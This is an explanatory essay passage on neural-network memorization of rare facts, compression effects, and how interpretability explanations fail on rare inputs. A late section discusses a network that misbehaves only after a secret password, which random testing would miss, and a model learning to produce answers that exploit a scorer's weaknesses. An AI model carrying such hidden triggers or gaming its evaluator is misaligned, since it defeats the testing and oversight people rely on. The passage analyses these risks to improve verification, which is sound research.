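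Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 groups, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group, and each one the learner gets wrong adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%. If a learner doesn't fit the examples that are alone in their group, its error is about 7 percentage points higher.

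By the formulas for this example, training includes about 12,700 different groups, and about 8,500 of them appear only once. If the learner kept a table with one entry per group, two thirds of the entries would be for groups it had seen once, but those groups would supply only about 8% of future inputs.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. Groups with frequencies near 1/n must make up a good part of the data. Without them, nearly all the single examples come from groups too rare to affect the error much, and in one such case Feldman shows that ignoring all of these examples raises the error by at most 1/n. The theorem also assumes that the learner doesn't know how common each group is. Feldman describes data in which half the inputs come from groups with frequency 1/n and half from groups with frequency 1/n². A learner that knew each group's frequency could skip all the rarer groups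 with almost no increase in error. A learner that doesn't know, and fits only half its single examples, does more than 13 points worse than the best possible. Memorization is also unnecessary if the learner can work out a rare group's label from the rest of the data. Fitting an example only helps if it changes the network's answers for the rest of that example's group.

In later experiments on images, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorized examples from the training data significantly reduced accuracy. They also found many pairs in which removing one unusual training image made the network fail on a similar test image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a network deal with combinations of them.

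### Why the bits add up

Labels are short, so Feldman's theorem doesn't by itself require a large network. Storing one of ten equally likely labels takes 3.3 bits, so storing the labels of all 8,500 single examples takes about 28,000 bits. Most of the storage would go to recognizing the groups.

A dataset of n examples with d bits each has nd bits. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, constructed tasks in which every learner with nearly the best possible accuracy must keep a fixed fraction of those bits.

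Brown and colleagues analyse a task in which every input is a list of yes-or-no features, and the learner has to name the group the input comes from. Each group fixes a small fraction of the features and leaves the rest to chance. With 10,000 features and 1,000 groups that have each appeared once, a group fixes roughly 350 features in their setting. The learner can't tell from one example which 350 they are, so it has to keep much of the list, although more than 96% of it is noise.

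Another task resembles predicting text. Each source has its own random string of d bits, and the learner sees the beginning of the string, cut off at a random point. Later it has to predict the bit that follows some other beginning of the same string. Because the question could concern any position, almost every bit might be needed. In the version without noise, a learner whose error is within ε of the best possible must keep at least

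(d + 1)/2 × (1 − H(2ε)) bits

for each string, where H is the same function as in the formula for listing an explanation's errors. With 1,000-bit strings and ε at 1%, this is about 430 bits out of the 500 that the learner sees on average.

These bounds count bits in the model, so they apply to any replacement that is equally accurate. But they come from a shortage of data, not from the difficulty of the task. For some tasks, including the one with groups, Brown and colleagues show that a much smaller model exists. Among 1,000 groups, about 17 of a group's fixed features are enough to recognize it with an error of around 1%. Listing those features takes about 240 bits per group, so the model would fit in about 30 kilobytes, while the 1,000 training examples fill more than a megabyte. Finding the smaller model requires more examples or prior knowledge of the groups.

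So it may be impossible to shrink a network using its own training data, even when a far smaller network does the task just as well. The memorized bits can come from how that particular network was trained, in which case a good replacement could leave them out even though an exact explanation would have to include them.

Brown and colleagues assume that the groups are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language and images. For example, what a network learns about foxes also helps it with wolves. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without this assumption. The number of examples also has to be comparable to the number of groups. If the two numbers are equal and all groups are equally common, about 37% of the examples are the only one from their group. With enough additional data, these single examples disappear and the bound becomes much weaker.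 *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) continues this work and finds that memorization is necessary in settings with many yes-or-no features and a single relevant example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that experiments on images and text support Feldman's theory, but says it is unclear how far such theoretical results extend to typical datasets.

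### How many bits a parameter can hold

Theory gives lower limits on how much information a learner must store. Researchers measure how much a network can store by training it on data whose information content they know exactly.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people. Each person has a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and the employer determines the city where the person works. Given the number of options for each detail, it takes about 48 bits to describe one person, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li turned the details into short biographies with varied wording, trained language models on them, and used each model's accuracy to calculate the least information it must have stored.

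After training on each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. This was true across many model sizes and shapes, and nearly true even without feedforward layers. A model with 100 million parameters can therefore store the details of about four million people. Other experiments showed that models can use such knowledge to answer questions, so the models had not just memorized sentences.

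When each fact was presented 100 times, the figure fell to 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li note that this result can also apply to rare knowledge within a larger training run. Rare facts may therefore take up about twice as many parameters per bit as common ones, which would increase the imbalance in the million-fact calculation.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memorization by training models on random strings. Such strings have no patterns, so if a trained model can encode them in fewer bits than they would otherwise need, it must have memorized something about them. As the training sets grew, the total saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. Storing parameters in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used to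 memorize more.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same method with random labels and very small transformers, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. A parameter's capacity evidently depends on what the network has to store and how it trains, but all three figures are far below the 16 bits a parameter usually occupies in a file.

These capacities limit how short an explanation can be. If a model were full of facts at 2 bits per parameter, a statement of everything it had stored would be at least an eighth the size of its 16-bit file, unless the reader already knew some of it. Ryan Greenblatt's guesses of 100 and 1,000 times shorter would then be impossible for a complete explanation. Readers' knowledge would not shorten it enough, because that knowledge helps most with common facts, which take up little of the storage. Few readers know the birth dates of millions of obscure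 people.

Real models are probably not that full. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much useless text, the models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge with each fact presented 100 times. Starting every useful passage with a marker, similar to a website's name, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

Real models are also trained on far more text than they could memorize. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about one bit for every 520 tokens, so it can keep details from only a tiny fraction of its training text and has to handle the rest with general patterns.

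### Facts and general skills

Neither capacity figure shows how a real network divides its parameters between rare facts and everything else. Morris and colleagues separate the two kinds of learning by comparing a model with a reference model that knows the general patterns of the data. If a model gives the right answer to "What is 2¹⁰⁰?", it may have memorized that line or it may be able to multiply. Roughly, they count as memorized only the bits that the model saves beyond what the reference saves:

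memorized bits = length given the reference − length given the reference and the model

On ordinary text, the models memorized particular passages until their capacity was full. With still more data, they memorized less and learned more patterns that apply to new text. Parameters can therefore switch from storing passages to storing general patterns as the dataset grows, and there may be no fixed division between the two uses.

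Badhe and colleagues describe a study in which small models prioritized rules over facts, while larger ones used their extra parameters to store facts and were worse at applying the rules to new cases. If this holds for large language models, the last parameters added mostly handle rare cases.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for the same thing in trained models. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as the year a little-known museum opened. A model can't deduce such a year, but good guessing can narrow it to about 500 candidates, which leaves about 9 bits to store. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters (R² = 0.91). The million-fact calculation behaves the same way, with each tenfold increase in storage adding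 16 percentage points.

Li also compared older and newer models. On standard tests of reasoning and general ability, newer models need far fewer parameters to get the same score, and one estimate is that ability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. Li found no such trend for obscure facts. Among models of a given size, accuracy on these facts rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it had followed the trend for general ability, it would have risen by 1.29 points a month. So engineers have learned to fit skills into fewer parameters but have made little or no progress in doing the same for facts.

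Part of the link with size comes from how Li chose the questions. Li dropped a question if a less capable reference model got it right and a more capable one got it wrong, which favours questions that larger models answer better. This filter would not so easily explain why newer models of the same size do no better. Li divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, procedures and language as a way of thinking about the results, but doesn't measure these shares.

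We can estimate how much room common knowledge needs. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together hold less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, that would fill less than 0.7% of a trillion-parameter model. The rest must hold rarer knowledge, general skills, or nothing of much use. Accuracy on obscure facts keeps rising with model size up to the largest models Li tested, so some of that space goes to rarer knowledge, but nobody knows whether most of it does.

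Storing facts also takes little arithmetic. In a mixture-of-experts model, each input passes through only a few of many alternative blocks. Allen-Zhu and Li tested such models with 32 blocks per layer, which used 8.8% of their parameters on any input. Ordinary models of the same total size held only 1.3 times as many facts. Li likewise found that a mixture-of-experts model's total number of parameters predicts its factual accuracy better than the number it uses on each input. A network that stores a long tail of facts can therefore need many parameters and bits of storage but few arithmetic steps per input.

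A model can look facts up in an outside collection of documents instead of storing them in its parameters. Badhe and colleagues mention this as one remedy, and Li cites a study in which it worked for little-known facts that models could not recall. The network can then be smaller, but an exact replacement still needs the documents, so their length counts towards the total description length.

### Does compression damage rare cases first?

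If rare cases depend on weights that common cases hardly use, then deleting or rounding weights should harm rare cases more. Training gives another reason to expect this. Badhe and colleagues explain that a fact influences the weights in proportion to how often it occurs, so training reinforces common facts strongly and regularly, while later updates can overwrite rare ones. They also report theoretical work on superposition in which rare features get the directions that overlap most with other features, which should make the rare features easier to disturb.

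Feldman's theory predicts how large the effect is for a learner that can only half memorize its examples, a limit that compression might impose. In one calculation, a population has two parts with 5,000 groups each, but one part supplies 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. The limit raises the error by about 1.5 percentage points in the part with more examples and 3.5 points in the part with fewer.

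Sara Hooker and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on image classifiers in 2019 and 2020, and Feldman reports that they confirmed it. Compression reduced accuracy more for some groups than for others, and errors increased most on unusual images.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding a language model's parameters to 8 bits erased none of the invented biographies it had stored, even when the model was filled to capacity. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7, a loss of about two thirds. Ordinary models often lose little average accuracy at 4 bits, perhaps because they are less full or because standard tests include few questions about rare facts.

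In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) compared popular and rare facts directly. They applied 11 pruning and quantization methods at various strengths to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Their main test was PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, which they split into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Before compression, accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher on the most popular third than on either of the others.

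In absolute terms, popular facts stayed ahead. They remained the most accurate group under nearly every setting that left the model working. Wu and colleagues then calculated what share of its original accuracy each group kept:

retention = accuracy after compression / accuracy before compression

By this measure the order reversed, and rare facts had higher retention than popular ones in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting. The difference was small for most 4-bit quantization and large for some kinds of pruning. On a second test, Head-to-Tail, rare facts had higher retention in 82 of 105 combinations.

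Both results can be true. If accuracy falls from 46% to 28% on popular facts and from 14.5% to 10.9% on rare ones, the network is still much more accurate on popular facts, but it has kept 61% of its original accuracy on them and 75% on rare ones.

The low starting accuracy on rare facts makes this comparison hard to interpret, because some right answers are guesses. A model that has never met a village may still guess its country from the sound of the name. Suppose that guesses are right 10% of the time, and that the model has stored 40% of the popular facts and 5% of the rare ones. Compression then destroys half the stored popular facts and four fifths of the stored rare ones:

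| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored before | 40% | 5% |
| Accuracy before, with guesses | 46% | 14.5% |
| Stored after | 20% | 1% |
| Accuracy after, with guesses | 28% | 10.9% |
| Stored facts lost | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy retained | 61% | 75% |

In this invented case, compression damages memory of rare facts much more than memory of common facts, but retention gives the opposite impression because most right answers about rare subjects were guesses, and the model can still guess. PopQA's scoring could add to the effect, since an answer counts as right if it contains the correct phrase anywhere.

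Wu and colleagues also counted how many individual questions went from a right answer to a wrong one after compression. Popular facts had the higher loss in 93 of 105 combinations on PopQA, but in only 48 of 105 on Head-to-Tail. The problem remains with this measure, because the invented case gives losses of 39% for popular facts and 25% for rare ones if the compressed model makes the same guesses as before.

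But low starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the middle third of PopQA would have behaved like the rare third, because both started about equally far behind the popular facts. After one mild form of pruning, the rare third lost 19% of its right answers, while the middle and popular thirds each lost 38% to 40%. Guessing could still account for this if the rare third contains more questions with easily guessed answers. To check, one could compare only questions of the same kind, such as birthplaces, and subtract the score a model gets when it can't know the answer, for instance because the names are invented.

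Averages can also hide many errors in individual answers. Mild compression did little apparent damage on standard measures, but 22% to 35% of the answers that had been right on PopQA became wrong. The compressed models were often still moderately confident in the new answers.

Wu and colleagues' results therefore count against the simple prediction that compression removes rare facts first, at least as measured by PopQA. But they don't clearly test whether rare facts take up most of the parameters. Models of this size never stored most of the facts in the rarest third, so compression could not remove them. A better test would use facts that the model has certainly learned and that appeared a known number of times in training, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies.

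## Can an explanation be right on ordinary inputs and miss the rare ones?

If a network uses most of its parameters for rare cases, a short explanation could leave those parameters out and still match the network nearly all the time.

To state this exactly, let f be the network, g an executable explanation and D the input distribution. Split the network's parameters into an explained part θ₁ and an unexplained part θ₂. The explanation is partially faithful, with error rate ε, if there is a set R of rare inputs such that:

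1. An input drawn from D falls in R with probability at most ε.
2. On every input outside R, g gives the same output as f.
3. On every input outside R, replacing θ₂ with fixed default values leaves f's output unchanged.

Nothing here limits how much information θ₂ holds. For example, a network might answer yes or no for each of a million product codes. A thousand popular codes make up 99.9% of the questions, and for these the answer is yes if the code is even and no if it is odd. The network has memorized random answers for the other 999,000 codes. The rule "yes if even" fits in a line of code and matches the network on at least 99.9% of questions. But almost every list of 999,000 random answers takes about 999,000 bits to describe, so an exact replacement for the network would need about 125 kilobytes.

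How far engineers can shrink this network depends on how much extra loss they allow. If a replacement gives both answers equal probability on the rare codes, its loss is 1 bit higher on one question in a thousand, or 0.001 bits higher on average. Engineers who tolerate a rise of 0.01 bits can throw nearly everything away. If they tolerate only 0.0001 bits, and the rare codes are equally common, they have to keep about 90% of the memorized information. They would then report that the network barely compresses, even though a one-line rule explains almost everything it does in practice.

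So a short explanation that is right 99.9% of the time doesn't imply that the network could be made smaller without loss, only that a smaller replacement could handle the popular codes.

Real demand probably falls off more smoothly than in this example, so a very accurate explanation would have to be long. If a million facts follow Zipf's law, as in the previous section's calculation, an explanation needs 87% of the facts to cover 99% of the questions, and nearly 99% to cover 99.9%. A short explanation would then be right on most questions but not on nearly all. If demand falls faster, in inverse proportion to rank to the power of 1.5, half a percent of the facts covers 99% of the questions.

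### How little random tests reveal

The obvious way to check an explanation is to run it and the network on random inputs and count the disagreements. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of seeing none in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an explanation disagrees with the network on 3 in 10,000 inputs, 10,000 random tests have a 5% chance of finding no disagreement. So 10,000 tests without a disagreement rule out, with 95% confidence, only disagreement rates above about 3 in 10,000. An explanation with that rate would be wrong about 300,000 times in a billion uses. In general, n tests without a disagreement rule out rates above about 3/n at this confidence level.

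| Random tests, no disagreement | Highest rate still plausible | Cases in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

All of this assumes that the tests draw inputs with the same frequencies as real use.

An explanation will rarely match a language model's output probabilities exactly, so researchers measure the size of the difference. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) calculated how many random inputs they need to bound the high percentiles of this difference. With 1,049 inputs, they can be 95% confident that the 99.5th percentile of the measured differences is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. To bound the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin one-tenth as wide, they need 31,236 inputs.

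They then examined three published circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that researchers believe performs a certain task. One picks the right name to complete the sentences that Gupta and colleagues used, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Another predicts a year later than a given one, and the third predicts the next parameter in the description of a Python function. To isolate each circuit, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with activity from another prompt. They measured how much the circuit's predictions differed from the full network's using KL divergence, which is the extra loss from predicting with the circuit's probabilities when the network's are correct.

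| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst cases for the name circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when the object is romantic. The circuit for years did better, and its most likely answer matched the network's even in its ten worst cases.

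The name circuit is not a clean example of an explanation that fails only on rare inputs, though. Its average divergence of 5.15 is large, partly because the test mixed prompts more freely than the original studies did. The test sentences also used only eight objects, so a kiss or a necklace appeared in about a quarter of them. Such sentences are much rarer in ordinary text, so the problem would barely show in an average over it.

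A circuit that is faithful on average can still fail on a small group of prompts. If its average error is 0.01, its error could be 0.5 on a group that makes up 2% of the prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a circuit as ε-faithful if it nearly matches the network's performance over a distribution of prompts, and concludes that the circuit is equally faithful on any subset of them. That is true only if the tolerance ε applies to every prompt. The paper also considers models in which two very different circuits are both faithful on the same prompts. Such circuits could still disagree on rare prompts, and a test on ordinary ones would give no reason to prefer either.

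### A simplified network meets new brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested how simplified versions of a network behave on inputs unlike its training data. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested at most ten deep. The networks had to predict closing brackets whose opening partners were at least ten positions back.

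Each layer had one attention head. In a head, every position in the string produces a query and a key, which here are lists of 32 numbers, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match its query. The first layer computed how deeply nested each position was, and the second used this depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. People had already designed a similar algorithm by hand.

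Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer by collecting its keys and queries on 1,000 training strings and keeping only the directions that account for most of their size. With only four of the 32 dimensions left, the network made almost the same predictions as before on new strings with familiar structures. (A string's structure is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of their type.) This simplification would also make the head smaller, since 256 numbers could replace the 2,048 in its key and query matrices.

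On unfamiliar structures, the original network was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers. On strings nested more than ten levels deep, the original got about 75% right. A simplified version with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Replacing each key and query with the centre of its cluster had the same weakness. The simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lost detail needed to tell similar depths apart.

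Another simplification kept the vectors unchanged and gave all the attention to the best-matching position. It agreed closely with the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. At those depths, the right bracket was sometimes the best match in the original, but some of the attention still went to other brackets. Someone relying on this simplification would expect the network to succeed in cases where it fails.

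These are not quite failures on rare inputs. Nesting beyond ten levels never occurred in training, while unfamiliar structures are normal, because so many are possible that almost every fresh string from the training distribution has a new one. Friedman and colleagues report that results on fresh strings were nearly identical to those on long strings with unfamiliar structures. The simplification was therefore wrong on many ordinary inputs, but four dimensions looked sufficient because the test used only short strings, of at most 30 symbols.

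They repeated the experiment on computer code, using four-layer networks that predict the next character of a Java function and simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified networks consistently agreed with the originals more on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Deeper nesting in the Java code made no visible difference to agreement, perhaps because the surrounding code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

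The drop between languages was larger for closing brackets and for names that appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and keywords. One head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Reducing this head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

Fitting the simplification to more varied data might remove some of these failures. But Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can be essential on unfamiliar inputs even if it accounts for little of the variation in a network's activity, and a method that keeps only the directions with the most variation will drop it. Their networks were small, and they simplified one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit at once could cause larger discrepancies.

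### Other texts and other prompts

Explanations of larger language models also depend on the text used to fit them. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A model's activations on any kind of text lie mostly along a limited number of directions, and a dictionary trained on that text learns to cover them. On another kind of text, the main directions change and the dictionary no longer fits. Lim and colleagues proved that when activations are projected onto the dictionary's main directions, the avoidable part of the error grows roughly with the square of the mismatch between those directions and the main directions of the new text.

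They tested dictionaries for GPT-2 and a Pythia model on recent web text, financial filings, and prompts designed to elicit false statements. They also tried a repair that uses about 2,000 activations from the new text to adjust the direction each entry writes to, while leaving the entries' activity unchanged. For GPT-2's transcoder on the false-statement prompts, the repair reduced the change in loss from using the dictionary's reconstruction from 0.047 to 0.001. For Pythia, the reduction was only from 0.035 to 0.028.

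In one example, GPT-2 was about to predict "American". In the original dictionary, the three selected entries together favoured other words over nationalities. After the repair, the same entries favoured nationalities, although their activity was unchanged. So an account of what an entry does can change with the text even if the entry responds to the same things.

The improvement Lim and colleagues got from refitting only indirectly measures the harm done by the change of text. Their measure of mismatch is also incomplete. When they removed the mismatch entirely but skipped the second step of the repair, one score for whether the dictionary had found the causally important entries fell from 0.74 to 0.44.

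Circuits have similar trouble with new prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the wording, difficulty or subject of four simple tasks. They found a circuit for each variant, usually keeping 5% of the network's connections, and tried it on the other variants. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. Overall, a circuit worked on another variant's prompts 63% of the time.

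Some failures were large. In one task, the network gets a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to identify what a certain box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions, where 1 means it fully matches the network, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

A circuit can also score well while combining several mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed this task with addition, the resulting circuit scored 0.70 on the box prompts and 0.92 on the addition prompts. The circuits for the separate tasks failed on each other's prompts, and nearly all of the combined circuit's connections came from one or both of them. The usual software ranks connections by their average importance over all the prompts. A connection that is vital on only 1% of prompts gets a low average, so the software may leave out part of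 a rarely used mechanism.

Sometimes the parts of a circuit carry over to new prompts, but the explanation of their role no longer holds. Researchers had described the name circuit in GPT-2 as a simple procedure: list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added "Mary was happy" to the prompt, so that both names occurred twice and the procedure should fail. GPT-2 still preferred the right name with about 89% confidence.

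The isolated circuit did even better than GPT-2 on the changed prompts. Its score lead for the right name was 90% as large as the full network's on the original prompts, 129% with one extra mention of Mary, and 259% with two. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. Switching off everything outside the circuit also blocked the information that Mary had been repeated, so the circuit could detect only the repetition of John. As with the simplified attention in the bracket network, the explanation predicted better performance than the network achieves. New circuits for the changed prompts used all the same components as the original, with some extra connections.

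*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt in this task and finds that the circuits group by prompt format. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, has six tests of a circuit, including one of performance on a related task.

### If the danger is in the edge cases

In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. An interpretation that drops these edge cases tells people less about how the model works, and it is less useful for safety because risks often arise in them. They quoted the psychologist Bob Rehder, who wrote that explanation makes learners look for general patterns and "may cause them to overlook exceptions".

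In the language model BERT, the sentences that most strongly activated a certain unit shared a clear pattern in one dataset but not in another. In DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, but those components did worse when the format changed slightly. Based on the BERT work, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Position* that testing an explanation only on the data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. They recommend changing the inputs so that the proposed mechanism should still work but any shortcut the network might be using instead should fail.

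The evidence on brackets, dictionaries and circuits supports this concern. But the concern also weakens the argument from size that Hendrycks and Hiscott made in the same essay. If most of a model's complexity handles edge cases, its size is no evidence against a short explanation of its ordinary behaviour. This leaves open whether such an explanation would be useful.

An explanation that misses rare inputs is better suited to finding faults than to proving that there are none. Suppose a hospital suspects that its network detects pneumonia from a label printed in the corner of the scan. An explanation that is right on 99.9% of scans is enough to confirm this. Showing that the network never relies on the label requires a more complete explanation, unless a single operation guarantees it, as the cap guarantees a maximum dose in the earlier example of a network that recommends drug doses.

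People can also state which inputs an explanation covers and monitor for those it misses. An executable explanation can run alongside the network on every real input, and a program can hold back any output on which the two disagree, without knowing the right answer. If they disagree on 3 in 10,000 inputs, a billion uses would produce 300,000 such cases, and reading a sample of them would show what kinds of input the explanation misses. For explanations that cannot run, a program could check for unusual activity in the unexplained parts, or for the change in main directions that Lim and colleagues measure from unlabelled text.

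Stating the scope can take more space than the explanation itself. In the product code example, listing which thousand codes are popular takes about 11,400 bits, far more than the rule "yes if even". For language models, Rai and colleagues tried sorting prompts into groups by which connections matter. The sorting separated the variants in all seven pairs whose circuits failed in both directions, but was not consistently better than random grouping in the other pairs. Researchers still don't know how to assign a new prompt to a group, or what to do with groups that nobody can describe in words.

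Monitoring output also comes too late for some decisions, such as whether to release a model at all. And rare inputs may become common. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that adversaries search for edge cases and exploit them. Suppose a network misbehaves only after a certain eight-letter password. A random eight-letter string has about one chance in 209 billion of being that password, so random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who knows it can use it every time. Training can also make rare inputs common. If researchers edit a model that scores another model's answers, the second model may learn to produce exactly the kind of answer on which the edit fails.

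### Testing the unexplained remainder

Since random inputs reveal so little, researchers can search for failures instead. Bushnaq and colleagues did this in the adversarial test of their decomposed language model. The longer they searched for a damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the further the predictions moved from the original model's:

| Search steps | Divergence from the original model |
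|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 cuts the probability of a typical next token to a little under half its original value. After 160 steps, the predictions are unrelated to the original ones.

The strictness of the test also affects the length of the explanation. The model correctly predicts ">" after "< u , v", and Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 subcomponents that reproduce this prediction when everything else is off. These 14 failed completely under the adversarial search. When they pruned under adversarial search for the nearly identical prompt "< u", they got an explanation with 162 subcomponents.

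They want robustness mainly because they need it to combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of the model. If they have explained two texts separately, the subcomponents for both should still give the right predictions on each text when all of them are switched on together.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't ask for complete robustness, but they have no fully satisfying answer to how much is enough. They suggest starting with the combinations of parts that researchers might realistically remove and the inputs on which they would then study the model. If a decomposition is reliable for those, failures elsewhere may not matter. They think the idle parts become important only for extremely rare combinations of removed parts and inputs. Still, they suspect that a decomposition could be much more robust than their present one.

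Such a search only partly answers the objection about edge cases, because it varies which parts are active but uses only ordinary text. A mechanism that responds only to a password contributes nothing on ordinary text, however strongly it is activated, so even a perfect test of this kind would miss it. The decomposition does show where such a mechanism might be, because the subcomponents and a small remainder must add up to the original weights. About 29,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents almost never mattered on the text the researchers used, so they are natural places to look.

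*Query Circuits* (2025) reports that another common check is to remove the circuit and run only the rest of the network. If performance collapses, the circuit was necessary. But even if the rest of the network can't do the task alone, it may still change the answer on some inputs.

Finding the rare inputs where an explanation fails requires searching over inputs. For small networks, software can do this exhaustively within a limited region. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. A verification program then tries to prove that their outputs differ by no more than a set amount for every input within a certain distance of the known examples. A similar proof covers every value that the parts outside the circuit could have for inputs in such a region. In their experiments on image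 networks, circuits checked only on samples could fail after tiny changes to the image. The proofs apply only close to the known examples, so they would not reveal a mechanism that responds to a very different image.
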